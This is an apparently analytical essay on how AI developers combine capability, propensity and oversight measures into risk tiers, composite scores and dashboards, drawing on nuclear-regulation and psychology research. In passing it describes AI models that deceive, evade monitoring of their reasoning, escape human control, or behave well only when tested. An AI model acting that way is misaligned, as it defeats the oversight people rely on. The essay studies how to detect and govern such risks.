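OpenAI combines its conditions in the description of each risk tier. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European rules on advanced AI. When it published the document on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its own approach. The loss-of-control tiers cover a model's autonomy, ability to deceive and potential for unauthorised action. The table separates each tier's conditions on general ability from its conditions on awareness and evasion.

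| Tier | Ability to do work | Awareness and evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex, multi-step tasks, but not at a level close to expert humans | Shows basic awareness of its situation when testers draw it out; deceives in narrow, heavily prompted cases |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert human on complex, sustained tasks | Can reliably evade many kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
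| 3 | Surpasses the most expert humans on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Is aware and stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control |

The framework doesn't specify whether a model must meet both halves of a loss-of-control tier's description. For cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the third tier has an "OR" between two abilities, so either is enough. The loss-of-control tiers have no "OR", so the natural reading is that a model must fit the whole description.

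On that reading, some models don't fit any tier. A model that matches human experts but can't hide from monitors is too able for tier 1 and not evasive enough for tier 2. A model that works poorly but is very good at avoiding detection has the opposite problem. Both cases are plausible. Caputo and colleagues warn that capability tests can miss risks from models with "jagged" profiles, which are strong in some areas and weak in others.

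OpenAI could handle a half-met description in three ways. It could assign the highest tier that the model fully meets, a conjunctive rule that would put the expert model without stealth below tier 2. It could assign the highest tier that the model meets in any respect, a disjunctive rule that would put the same model in tier 2. Or it could give a partial match its own lower tier, which would at least leave no model without a tier. Caputo and colleagues suggest something similar for risks that are hard to quantify: the top tier would mean that a harmful scenario had fully come true, and lower tiers would mean that parts of it had appeared.

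In practice, OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It also calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI improving itself. Using judgement allows sensible decisions about unusual models, but outsiders can't predict those decisions, and managers under pressure to release a model can argue that the part of the threshold it hasn't met is the part that matters.

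The tiers also describe how well a model can deceive but barely cover its propensity to deceive, meaning how often it does so unprompted. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, but that behavior alone would not have moved the model up a tier.

### When the conditions are real but the readings are wrong

The main objection to conjunctive rules is that they clear a dangerous model if a single measurement fails to detect one of the three conditions for harm. Harm may well require all three conditions to hold together, but a company has only its measurements of them, and any of those can be wrong.

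The rule can therefore never detect more dangerous models than its least sensitive measure does. Suppose the propensity measure in the example detects only 30% of dangerous models, because most of them behave well in tests, while the other two measures still detect 80% each. The conjunctive rule would then detect 19% of dangerous models, and the disjunctive rule would detect 97%.

Tests do miss bad behaviour in this way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long-running tasks, that failed during limited internal use in new ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model. If a rule had required a bad result on those evaluations first, the pause would have come too late. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI used what it had learned to build new evaluations and add monitoring of whole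 sequences of actions.

Defenders of conjunction can reply that this is a problem with the thresholds, and that a company can treat a threshold as crossed when the reading is doubtful. OpenAI has done so when it could not rule out that a model had reached a capability threshold. Campos and colleagues want evaluations to estimate the upper bound of what a model can do, with independent experts checking the methods. Caputo and colleagues propose safety buffers to keep borderline models from being placed in too low a tier, with larger buffers for more severe risks.

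The arithmetic supports this reply. If all three rules in the example are set to the same overall false-alarm rate of 0.10, "any one" catches 94.5% of dangerous models, "all three" catches 93.8% and "two of three" catches 97.0%. These figures again assume independent errors and scores that follow bell curves of equal width. The choice between "any one" and "all three" makes little difference once the thresholds suit the rule. "All three" did so badly earlier because it kept thresholds suited to a single measure.

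Requiring two readings to cross also makes sense causally, even though harm needs all three conditions. Once two have crossed, the case for the model's safety depends entirely on the third reading, which may be wrong.

A conjunctive rule needs very sensitive thresholds. It reaches 93.8% only if each reading flags 46% of safe models. Managers who saw so many false alarms would be tempted to raise the thresholds, and each small increase would let more dangerous models through. They would also have to choose the thresholds without knowing the real detection rates.

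## Adding the measures into one composite score

The rules so far turn each reading into a yes or a no, regardless of how far it is from its threshold, which can lose a lot of information. In the invented example, with bell-curve scores, none of the rules would stop a model that scores just below all three thresholds, or a model whose three scores are exactly average for a safe model. But about 1 in 25 of the models just below the thresholds would be dangerous, compared with fewer than 1 in 80,000 of the models with average scores.

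A composite score keeps this information because it is calculated from the readings themselves, most simply by adding them up. If the errors in the readings are independent and the company sets the cut-off to stop 10% of safe models, the sum catches 99.2% of dangerous models, compared with 97.0% for the two-of-three rule. Alternatively, the company could set the cut-off to catch 97.0% of dangerous models and stop only 3.6% of safe ones.

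Adding works this well partly because, in this example, the three readings are equally informative and dangerous models tend to score badly on all of them. A sum would be worse at catching a model with one alarming reading and two reassuring ones, since the reassuring readings can offset the alarming one.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for people who rank countries on things like innovation or sustainability, says that readers find one number easier to interpret than many separate indicators and can use it to follow progress over time. For example, an AI company might notice that its composite score had worsened over five releases even though no single measure had crossed its threshold. The OECD also warns that composites can lead readers to simplistic conclusions, and that people may fight over which indicators to include and how to weight them.

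### How well simple sums predict

The best-known evidence for simple sums comes from psychology. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared several ways of predicting an outcome from several pieces of information. Human judges weigh the information themselves, statistical regression finds the weights that best fit past cases, and a simple sum puts all the inputs on the same scale and adds them with equal weights. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcomes, where 1 would be perfect.

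| Outcome | Average human judge | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of 90 graduate students, with two groups of judges | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

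Equal weights beat the average judge every time and beat regression in two of the three cases that allow a comparison. *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's later summary that an equal-weight formula will probably predict new cases about as well as regression.

Regression can do worse than equal weights because, in a small sample, it fits its weights to chance patterns in the data. According to Dawes, regression needs 15 or 20 cases per input before it does better than equal weights. Huang and colleagues used 29 evaluation tasks, so regression would need 435 to 580 models with known outcomes, and they had 13 models. Moderately wrong weights also do little damage. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80.

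Dawes thought that people are good at choosing what information to look at but bad at combining it. In one study he cites, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded their features and rated the overall severity of each case. The ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

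This is encouraging for AI, because Dawes also recommended simple sums for outcomes that nobody can measure, such as whether an applicant to graduate school would eventually achieve "professional self-actualization". The inputs have to be on a common scale, and we have to know whether a higher value of each is better or worse, whatever the other inputs are. Propensity measures don't always meet that last condition. A low rate of misbehaviour is normally a good sign, but in a model that recognises tests it may show only that the model behaves well when it is being tested.

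A harder problem is that Dawes's evidence concerns rankings. Critics objected that a correlation ignores how serious different kinds of mistake are, such as rejecting a good student or admitting a weak one. He replied that most such decisions involve picking the best from a set, so a good ranking is what matters. That reply doesn't help a company deciding whether to release one model, since the safest of ten models may still be too dangerous to release. The studies therefore support adding readings up, but they help little in choosing the cut-off.

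The correlations are also modest. The equal-weight formula has a correlation of 0.48 with faculty ratings, so it explains about 23% of their variation. That is far more than the admissions committee's 4%, but still a weak basis for a release decision. Huang and colleagues' score had a higher correlation (0.84), but it was tested only against simulated failures.

### Choosing the inputs and putting them on one scale

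The OECD advises people building a composite score to first define what they want to measure, then choose inputs because they fit that definition rather than because data are available. This is a reason to include oversight in a score for loss-of-control risk, even though capability is easier to test.

The next step is normalisation, which means converting the inputs to a common scale. A company can't sensibly add a task length in hours to a percentage of missed misbehaviour. The OECD describes several methods. Builders can replace each value by its rank, or express it as a number of standard deviations above or below the average, or measure its distance from a fixed reference point. They can also use min-max normalisation, which gives the lowest value 0, the highest value 1 and everything else a place in between:

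normalised value = (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The result depends on the units. Suppose three models can complete tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes, 4 hours and 16 hours, and the company scores them from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest. If it counts in minutes, the 4-hour model gets 0.24. If it counts in doublings, the same model gets 0.67, because it is four doublings above the weakest and two below the strongest. Both methods are valid, so someone has to decide whether the danger grows by the same amount with each extra hour or with each doubling.

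Normalisation can reverse a finding. In a study that Dawes discusses, Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict from financial ratios which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. Libby then built a formula to imitate each officer's judgements and found that 77% of the officers predicted better than their formulas. Many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, so Goldberg corrected for this and rebuilt the formulas. After the correction, 72% of the formulas predicted better than the officers.

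### When a new model changes everyone's score

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses min-max normalisation in a composite score for capability. The lab normalises each benchmark using the lowest and highest scores among all the models it evaluated. It then calculates two averages, one of the general benchmarks for skills such as coding, mathematics and reasoning, and one of the benchmarks for a specialist field such as cybersecurity. Each average makes up half of the final score.

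The lowest and highest values come from the pool of models, so each model's score depends on which others are in the pool. A simplified calculation with two of the lab's general benchmarks shows the effect. GAIA tests whether a model can answer questions that require web browsing and several steps of work, and USACO tests competitive programming. In the lab's results, GAIA scores ranged from 4.9 to 61.2 and USACO scores from 3.3 to 62.9. Now suppose the pool gains a new model that scores 60 on GAIA and 90 on USACO.

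| Model | GAIA | USACO | Average normalised score before | Average normalised score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.6 | 11.1 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Qwen-3-8b | 13.3 | 34.5 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Invented new model | 60 | 90 | – | 0.99 |

Both older models lose points and swap places, although neither has changed. The new model widens the range of USACO scores, so Qwen-3-8b's lead in programming shrinks on the normalised scale, while GPT-4o's lead on GAIA stays the same size.

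This does limited harm in a ranking that Shanghai AI Lab can recalculate for each edition. The lab also decides which models are too dangerous by assigning risk zones in each area, not by using the score. "Yellow lines" give early warning, and "red lines" mark outcomes the lab considers intolerable. The same method would be a serious flaw in a trigger rule. If a company restricted every model above 0.32 on this reduced score, GPT-4o would no longer be restricted once a stronger model appeared.

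The OECD says that builders who scale scores to the full range of the data must recalculate old scores whenever new data extend that range. They can instead fix the endpoints in a base year, though a new entry can then score above 1. Fixed endpoints are better for decisions. If a company defined 0 as no completed tasks and 1 as the performance of human experts, a cut-off of 0.8 would mean the same thing next year.

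### Weights and formulas

The usual way to combine normalised readings is a weighted average. With readings x₁, x₂ and x₃ and weights that add up to 1, the linear score is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

and the geometric score is

x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × x₃^w₃

With equal weights, readings of 90 and 10 have a linear average of 50 and a geometric average of 30. The geometric average penalises the low reading more heavily, so a developer gains more from improving it.

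The OECD points out that in both formulas a weight sets a rate of exchange between measures, although people tend to think of it as a measure of importance. If the linear weights for capability and oversight are 0.6 and 0.2, a gain of three points on oversight makes up for a loss of one point on capability. A company that would refuse that trade shouldn't use those weights, however important it considers capability.

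Equal weights can also give some benchmarks or skills more influence than others. Shanghai AI Lab gives its general and specialist groups of benchmarks half the score each. For cybersecurity, it has four specialist benchmarks and about a dozen general ones, so each specialist benchmark counts roughly three times as much as each general one. If two inputs measure nearly the same thing, that thing also counts twice. Within the general group, three benchmarks test coding and only one tests knowledge, so coding gets three times the weight of knowledge.

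Some composite scores give more weight to inputs with better data. The OECD cautions that this favours whatever is easy to measure. In an AI risk score, it would probably give more weight to capability, which has many established benchmarks, and less to oversight.

### The cut-off decides which rule the score follows

A composite score needs a cut-off before anyone can act on it, and if the inputs are yes-or-no, the cut-off determines which logical rule the score follows. Suppose a company has three measures, counts 1 for each reading that crosses its threshold and 0 for each that doesn't, and adds them up. Acting on a total of at least 1 is the disjunctive rule, at least 2 is the two-of-three rule, and 3 is the conjunctive rule. The detection and false-alarm rates are the same as for those rules, so a sum can improve on them only if its inputs record how high each reading is.

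Unequal weights produce other rules:

| Weights for capability, propensity and oversight | Cut-off | The company acts if |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | any reading crosses |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | at least two readings cross |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | all three readings cross |
| 2, 1, 1 | 2 | capability crosses, or propensity and oversight both do |
| 2, 1, 1 | 3 | capability crosses together with at least one of the others |
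| 3, 1, 1 | 3 | capability crosses |

With weights of 3, 1 and 1 and a cut-off of 3, propensity and oversight carry 40% of the total weight but can never affect the outcome. An outsider who saw only the weights would think the company took both measures into account.

Some sensible rules can't be written as a weighted sum with a cut-off. Suppose a company pairs risk and control indicators, as Campos and colleagues propose, for two dangers. It wants to stop a model if cyber capability is high and cyber safeguards are weak, or if biological capability is high and biological safeguards are weak. A mismatched pair, such as high cyber capability with weak biological safeguards, shouldn't trigger a stop. If both matching pairs reach the cut-off, the four weights add up to at least twice the cut-off. But if both mismatched pairs stay below it, the same four weights add up to less than twice the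 cut-off. No set of weights can do both, so the company would need a separate score for each danger.

When the inputs are graded, the cut-off is a number on the composite scale, such as 60 out of 100, which has no meaning by itself. Choosing a good cut-off would require knowing the detection rates, and nobody knows these for loss of control.

### The EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index

A recent public index lets readers change the formula and watch the result. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, describe the Systemic Risk Index, which the group EuroSafeAI hosts online. They sorted 19 public benchmarks under the four risks that the EU's Code specifies: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then ran 18 models on 1,188 test items, in three stages:

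1. The model answers the item as published. This result doesn't count towards the score, because models may have seen public benchmarks in training.
2. The model answers versions of the item that differ in wording, tone or framing, and is asked to reconsider its answer.
3. The model meets the same request in a simulated workplace, with background documents and some pressure to get the task done.

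Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher means safer. Where a benchmark has no fixed answer key, two AI models grade the responses. The models agreed with human raters almost as closely as two humans agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78 and 0.79 for the models and 0.82 for the humans). The human raters graded only five responses on loss of control. A human also compared 96 of the altered items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm.

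#### Average and worst case

Users can switch between two ways of summarising the results. The average view averages the scores on every version of every item from the second and third stages. The worst-case view averages the model's lowest score on each item. All 18 models score lower in the worst-case view, by between 14.76 and 36.59 points. The table shows the models with the smallest and largest drops, and two others.

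| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.85 | 73.09 | 14.76 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.35 | 50.28 | 22.07 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.31 | 49.28 | 23.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.42 | 35.83 | 36.59 |

Gemma, Qwen and Llama are practically tied on average, but Llama is more than 13 points behind the other two in the worst case. Anyone who saw only the average would miss this large difference in how consistently the models behave.

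Part of the fall, however, comes from how the worst-case score is calculated. Suppose a model responds safely to 90% of requests and its failures are random, so its average score is 90. If each item comes in five versions, the model responds safely to all five for only 0.9⁵ = 59% of items. Its worst-case score is therefore 59, even though no version is harder than any other. Adding more versions would lower the score further. The worst case is still useful, because someone who wants harmful help can ask repeatedly, but worst-case scores are comparable only between models tested on the same number of versions.

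#### Adding capability

Emmerson and colleagues also let users bring capability into the score. The measure they use, c, comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which rates models' general ability. They combine it with the safety score, s, in a weighted geometric mean:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

The user sets the weight w with a slider. At w = 0 the score depends only on safety, and at w = 1 it depends only on capability, with more capable models scoring lower. In a hypothetical example, model A behaves well and is very capable, while model B behaves less well and is much less capable.

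| Model | Safety, s | Capability, c | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 58 | 88 | 60.8 | 42 |
| B | 72 | 20 | 72 | 75.9 | 80 |

Model A looks safer at w = 0, and model B looks clearly safer at w = 0.5. They tie at a w of about 0.24. Further testing of the models could not settle whether w should be above or below 0.24, because that depends on how much good behaviour should count in favour of a model that could do great damage if it misbehaved.

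The formula has no oversight term, so a model gets the same score whether it runs under close monitoring or none. Suppose the company added oversight as a third factor with equal weight, and A's oversight rated 90 out of 100 while B's rated 30. A would then score 69.3 and B 55.7, putting A ahead again. Some of the missing information is available elsewhere. Emmerson and colleagues mention a leaderboard by the research organisation FAR.AI on how well safeguards resist attack, and an index by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, on companies' safety practices and governance.

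The index's loss of control score also depends on very little evidence, a single benchmark of forced-choice questions. These ask, for example, whether the model wants power or would side with other AI systems against the people in charge. The benchmark measures the model's answers, which may differ from what it does with real tools. The published overall scores match a plain average of the four risks, so this one benchmark makes up a quarter of the total. Harmful manipulation has eleven benchmarks on the dashboard, each making up about 2% of the total.

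#### What readers understood

Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard freely and then rate 13 statements about it on a five-point scale. Twenty agreed (a rating of 4 or 5) that they understood what the score represents, and 20 agreed that it was clear whether a higher score was better. Only 10 agreed that they understood what the score does not represent, and 12 agreed that the dashboard makes clear that one aggregate score isn't enough to call an organisation safe.

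The researchers used a small convenience sample and recorded what people said they understood, without testing whether they did. Even so, the pattern weakens the claim that composite scores are easy to read. People found the number easy to read but its limits much harder to see, even on a dashboard designed to make those limits visible. The limits would probably be even harder to see if a press release gave only the score.

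### Who may choose the weights

The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements", whatever method produces them. People building a composite score can derive the weights statistically or ask others for their views. In a budget allocation, for instance, each expert divides a fixed number of points among the indicators, though the task becomes too taxing with more than 10 or 12 indicators. Opinion polls are a cheaper alternative. The OECD finds that asking people is workable when there is a clear national policy to base the weights on, but for international comparisons there is often no such policy, or there are several that conflict. AI models used worldwide raise the same difficulty.

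Dawes describes a case in which equal weights ended a political dispute. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, which they said was better at stopping an attacker from firing back. Civil liberties and minority groups objected that it caused worse injuries. Both sides hired ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, instead asked the policymakers which properties of a bullet mattered and asked the ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those properties. The policymakers settled on stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders, but couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers suggested equal ones. The bullet chosen this way had more stopping power than the standard one and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it.

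An AI company could divide the work in the same way. Its testers would supply the readings, and someone who answers to the public, such as a regulator, would set the weights. At present the company usually does both, and it can adjust the weights after seeing the readings.

Equal weights were an easy compromise in Denver because one bullet happened to improve on the standard one in every respect that the two sides cared about. Dawes adds that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet, so any weights would have picked one of those eight. The choice of weights matters more when the options involve a trade-off, as models A and B do. Equal weights favour the weaker model, and a low weight on capability favours the better-behaved one.

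The slider in the Systemic Risk Index lets each reader choose the weights. That suits a public website meant to show how much the weights matter. It would be a poor basis for a decision, because a manager who wanted to release model A could choose a low w. The company, or preferably its regulator, should therefore fix the weights before the tests.

If people can't agree on one value of w, they can agree on a range and check whether the verdict is the same throughout it. This is a simple form of the sensitivity analysis that the OECD recommends. Suppose a model needs a score of at least 65 for release, and reasonable people put w somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6. Model B passes at every value in that range. Model A scores 75.9 when w is 0.2 and 56.5 when w is 0.6, and passes only if w is below about 0.41. A company that cleared model A would be relying on its choice of w and should have to defend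 that choice openly.

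## Keeping the measures apart and leaving the decision to people

A company that can't justify any particular weights can use a dashboard instead and let people decide.

The first reason to keep measures of AI risk apart is that they have different units. Suppose a new model can work alone on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, up from four, while the share of misbehaviour that the company's monitors miss has fallen from 5% to 3%. Nobody knows whether the new model is more or less likely to escape control, because nobody has data linking either measure to actual harm. Combining them into one score still requires deciding how much extra autonomy a given drop in missed misbehaviour offsets. A dashboard can show both changes without that decision.

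Merged scores can also differ for reasons that readers can't see. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies, giving Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The results differ largely because Stelling's group, at SaferAI, counted only the commitments in companies' policies, while other raters also count things like safety research.

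One reading can also change what another means. A low rate of misbehaviour is less reassuring if the model can tell when it is being tested, but a weighted sum gives it the same credit either way. Someone who thinks of this combination can add a term for it to the formula, but people who look at all the readings may notice combinations that nobody planned for. They can also discount a bad test, such as one with five questions or a broken tool.

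Deciding by judgement still involves an exchange rate between the measures. Anyone who releases the new model accepts four more hours of autonomy in return for better monitoring. If they don't write that down, nobody can check whether they would accept the same trade next time.

### Written judgements at OpenAI and Anthropic

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI sets test scores in advance that would suggest a model has reached a new risk tier, but the scores alone don't decide the tier. The company also considers evidence such as experts' attempts to make the model misbehave and evaluations by outside organisations. The "holistic judgment" mentioned earlier also considers how sound the test methods were.

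Under OpenAI's framework, hardly any test result forces a particular verdict. A high score may not prove that a model has reached a tier, since the tests only approximate the real danger. A low score may understate what the model can do, so OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound. Both points are correct, but they let the judges argue in either direction. OpenAI also commits to documenting why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that justification. This commitment is more useful because staff can check later whether any of those changes have happened.

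Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes a similar approach in the Risk Reports it introduced with its new Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Every three to six months, the company explains what its models can do, how they might cause harm and how its safeguards reduce the danger, and gives its view of the overall risk. The policy also provides for outside review in some circumstances.

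A written argument is better than an unrecorded meeting because critics can challenge a particular step. But the company that wants to release the model writes the argument and chooses which evidence to stress.

### What a bad reading obliges people to do

Some dashboards don't require anyone to act on them. For example, when AI companies launch a model, they usually publish a system card, a document that reports the model's test results. Outsiders can read the results and complain, but by then the company has normally decided to release the model.

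The EU's scoreboard of macroeconomic imbalances shows about a dozen headline indicators for each member country, most of them with thresholds, such as 60% of GDP for public debt. Under the 2011 regulation that set up the system, the European Commission must not read the scoreboard mechanically. Each year it must publish an economic interpretation of the figures, name the countries that may have an imbalance and review each of those in depth. A country can therefore cross several thresholds without facing a review if the Commission sees a harmless explanation.

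This gets someone to look at the problem, but it doesn't ensure that anyone acts. After a review, the Commission can find that a country has excessive imbalances and recommend a corrective procedure, which can end in fines for countries that use the euro. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2018 that the Commission had never recommended the procedure, although it had found excessive imbalances in several countries. The auditors wanted the Commission to recommend it whenever there was enough evidence, or explain publicly why it hadn't.

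### The Action Matrix

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, goes further and attaches a fixed response to its display. Its staff colour-code each problem inspectors find at a reactor by safety significance: Green for very low, White for low, Yellow for moderate and Red for high. Performance indicators, which the plant's owner reports every quarter, also get colours. A table called the Action Matrix then uses the colours to place the reactor in one of five columns. The current version of the table is in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026).

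| Column | Inputs | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All Green, apart from any White findings that the owner identified itself | Normal inspections |
| 2 | One or more other White inputs | An extra inspection |
| 3 | One Yellow | A broader extra inspection; the head of the NRC's regional office or a deputy meets senior managers |
| 4 | Two or more Yellow, or one Red | The most extensive inspection; the owner meets the NRC's commissioners, normally within six months; the NRC may order a shutdown |
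| 5 | Overall unacceptable performance | The plant may not operate |

The table combines rules that earlier sections treated separately. A single Red input puts a plant in Column 4, as under a disjunctive rule, while Yellow inputs follow a k-of-n rule with k = 2. No number of Green inputs can offset a Red one, so the table avoids the compensation that a weighted average allows. White inputs don't accumulate, so a plant with ten of them stays in Column 2.

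The NRC looks separately for patterns among small problems. If inspectors trace at least 20 findings in a year to human performance, or at least 12 to the way the plant finds and fixes its own problems, the NRC records a "cross-cutting theme". If the theme persists, usually through three assessments in a row, the staff open a formal issue and follow it up. A series of minor findings can therefore get the staff's attention without moving the plant to another column.

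The table sets strict rules for how closely the NRC inspects a plant, but much looser ones for whether the plant keeps running. Most of the legal steps in Column 4, including a shutdown order, are optional, and no count of colour ratings puts a plant in Column 5. The NRC uses its own judgement for the decision that most resembles halting an AI model. An AI company that copied the Action Matrix would get automatic investigations, but would still have to decide for itself when to halt a model.

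### One plant's path through the table

The Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts shows what a fixed table can add. It entered Column 3 in late 2013 after a series of unplanned shutdowns, according to the NRC (2015). It had two White inputs, both concerning events that could start an accident, and the rules at the time put any plant with two White inputs in one safety area into at least Column 3.

Both inputs stayed open for more than five quarters because Pilgrim did not pass the extra inspection needed to close them until June 2015. In May, inspectors had identified another problem, in the systems that limit an accident, and the NRC confirmed it as White on 1 September. The NRC moved the plant to Column 4, although it had already closed the two older inputs. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Increased Oversight at Pilgrim Nuclear Power Plant* explains that a long-standing weakness in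 one area and a new White finding in another together met the definition for that column.

Pilgrim stayed in Column 4 until March 2019. The NRC then moved it straight to Column 1, after improvements that had lasted throughout 2018.

None of the three findings was serious enough by itself to put a plant in Column 4. A committee that considered them one at a time could easily have decided that each was minor and that the owner was working on it. The table made the NRC respond because the problems had lasted and new ones were appearing elsewhere.

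### How well people combine evidence

Psychologists have tested for decades whether expert judgement beats a fixed formula. Dawes's comparisons favoured simple sums, but he chose only a handful of examples. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) gathered 136 studies in health and psychology that compared expert judgement with a formula on the same task, such as diagnosing a patient or predicting whether a prisoner would reoffend. They converted the results to a common scale and counted how often one method was clearly more accurate.

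The formula was clearly better in 63 studies, the experts were clearly better in 8, and they were about equal in the other 65. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. In seven of the eight studies where the experts were better, they had more information than the formula.

Later reviews had similar results. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) covered 56 years of research and found that statistical methods were about 13% more accurate than clinical judgement. Kuncel and colleagues (2013) looked at hiring and university admissions. When a formula combined the information about job applicants, its predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.28 when experts combined the information in their heads. Many of those experts knew the job and the organisation well.

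People did as well as the formula in nearly half of Grove's studies, but the results as a whole give reason to doubt that a committee will usually see something in the overall pattern that a formula would miss.

Defenders of judgement can reply that the researchers in these studies could check a formula against the known outcomes of thousands of patients, prisoners or employees, and drop it if it failed. No such record exists for loss of control, so a company can't tell whether its formula predicts well.

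This is a fair objection to trusting a formula, but it counts just as much against judgement. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it is reliable only where events follow regular patterns that experts can learn from feedback. Nobody has had such feedback on loss of control. The lack of past cases therefore removes much of the evidence for using formulas, but it isn't evidence for relying on committees.

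A sensible compromise is to have people judge each reading and a fixed rule combine their judgements. Dawes's biopsy example supports this. The NRC already works this way: people argue about the colour of each finding, and a table combines the colours.

In 2023, for instance, the agency provisionally rated a problem with an emergency diesel generator at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina as Yellow. The owner, Dominion Energy, then supplied an analysis showing that the generator could run for six hours in an emergency. The NRC concluded that the problem was less significant than it had thought and made the final rating White, as the American Nuclear Society's *NRC issues white safety finding to V.C. Summer* recounts. The table puts one White input in Column 2 and one Yellow in Column 3, so Dominion had a strong incentive to argue. But it had to argue about how long a generator runs, which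 engineers can check much more easily than a claim that the plant is safe overall.

### What company policies leave off the dashboard

People can only consider a measure in their decision if someone has taken it. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria, and the median total was 18%. Ten companies scored 10% or less for monitoring changes in risk from outside the model, such as attackers becoming more skilled or it becoming cheaper to draw out a model's abilities. The researchers described these companies as "tracking only model capabilities".

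The policies were also weak on safeguards. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its protections against misuse, such as a limit on how often users can get round a model's refusals. Eight scored zero for stating what they would have to show before trusting their measures against a misaligned model. A committee relying on these policies would learn much more about what a model can do than about whether its safeguards would work, and would have to guess how to allow for the gap.

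Stelling and colleagues found that the policies were also vague about decisions. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who has the final say or a veto. More than half of the companies scored zero on having a senior executive responsible for risk. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control are similarly vague, because it is unclear whether their criteria are joined by "and" or "or".

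These scores describe documents, and practice could be better or worse. A company may do more than it publishes, but it may also do less than it promises, as when xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share evaluation results. SaferAI also scored the companies against its own risk management proposals, which include the paired risk and control indicators described earlier. It assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, so the company's score does not reflect the later Risk Reports.

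### Committing in advance

A committee that meets after the results are in can nearly always find a reason to dismiss a bad one, such as an unrealistic test, a small sample or an overly harsh grader. Some of these reasons are valid, which makes the invalid ones harder to reject, especially when the launch date is close. Precommitment means deciding before the test what the company will do about each possible result.

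In the invented example, the two-of-three rule catches 9.0 of the 10 dangerous models and stops 28 of the 990 safe ones. Suppose a committee may overrule it, and clears half of the safe models that the rule stops but also 30% of the dangerous ones. The company now catches only 6.3 dangerous models and stops 14 safe ones. It lets through one more dangerous model for about every five safe models it spares, which is a terrible trade if the danger is loss of control.

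People who know a fixed rule can work around it, and any rule that penalises bad results discourages people from looking for them. For example, if a company must add safeguards once a model scores 60% on a benchmark, its staff have a reason to test less thoroughly and report 58%.

The NRC tried to deal with this problem in 2026. The commissioners decided that White findings that owners identify themselves should no longer count in the Action Matrix, though inspectors still follow them up (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Owners therefore have less reason to avoid looking for problems, but they also have a new reason to claim that they found a problem first, and the commissioners told their staff to define clearly what counts as identified by the owner. An AI company could likewise respond more mildly to misbehaviour that its own testers find and report, as long as it still fixes the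 cause.

People can also rewrite a fixed rule. The NRC has twice made it harder for White inputs to move a plant to Column 3.

| Period | White inputs in one safety area needed for Column 3 |
|---|---|
| Until December 2015 | 2 |
| December 2015 to May 2026 | 3 |
| Since May 2026 | No number is enough |

The first change came three months after Pilgrim entered Column 4. The 2023 edition of the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* still has the threshold of three. Under the current table, Pilgrim's three White inputs would leave it in Column 2, so the NRC has dropped the feature of the rule that flagged Pilgrim.

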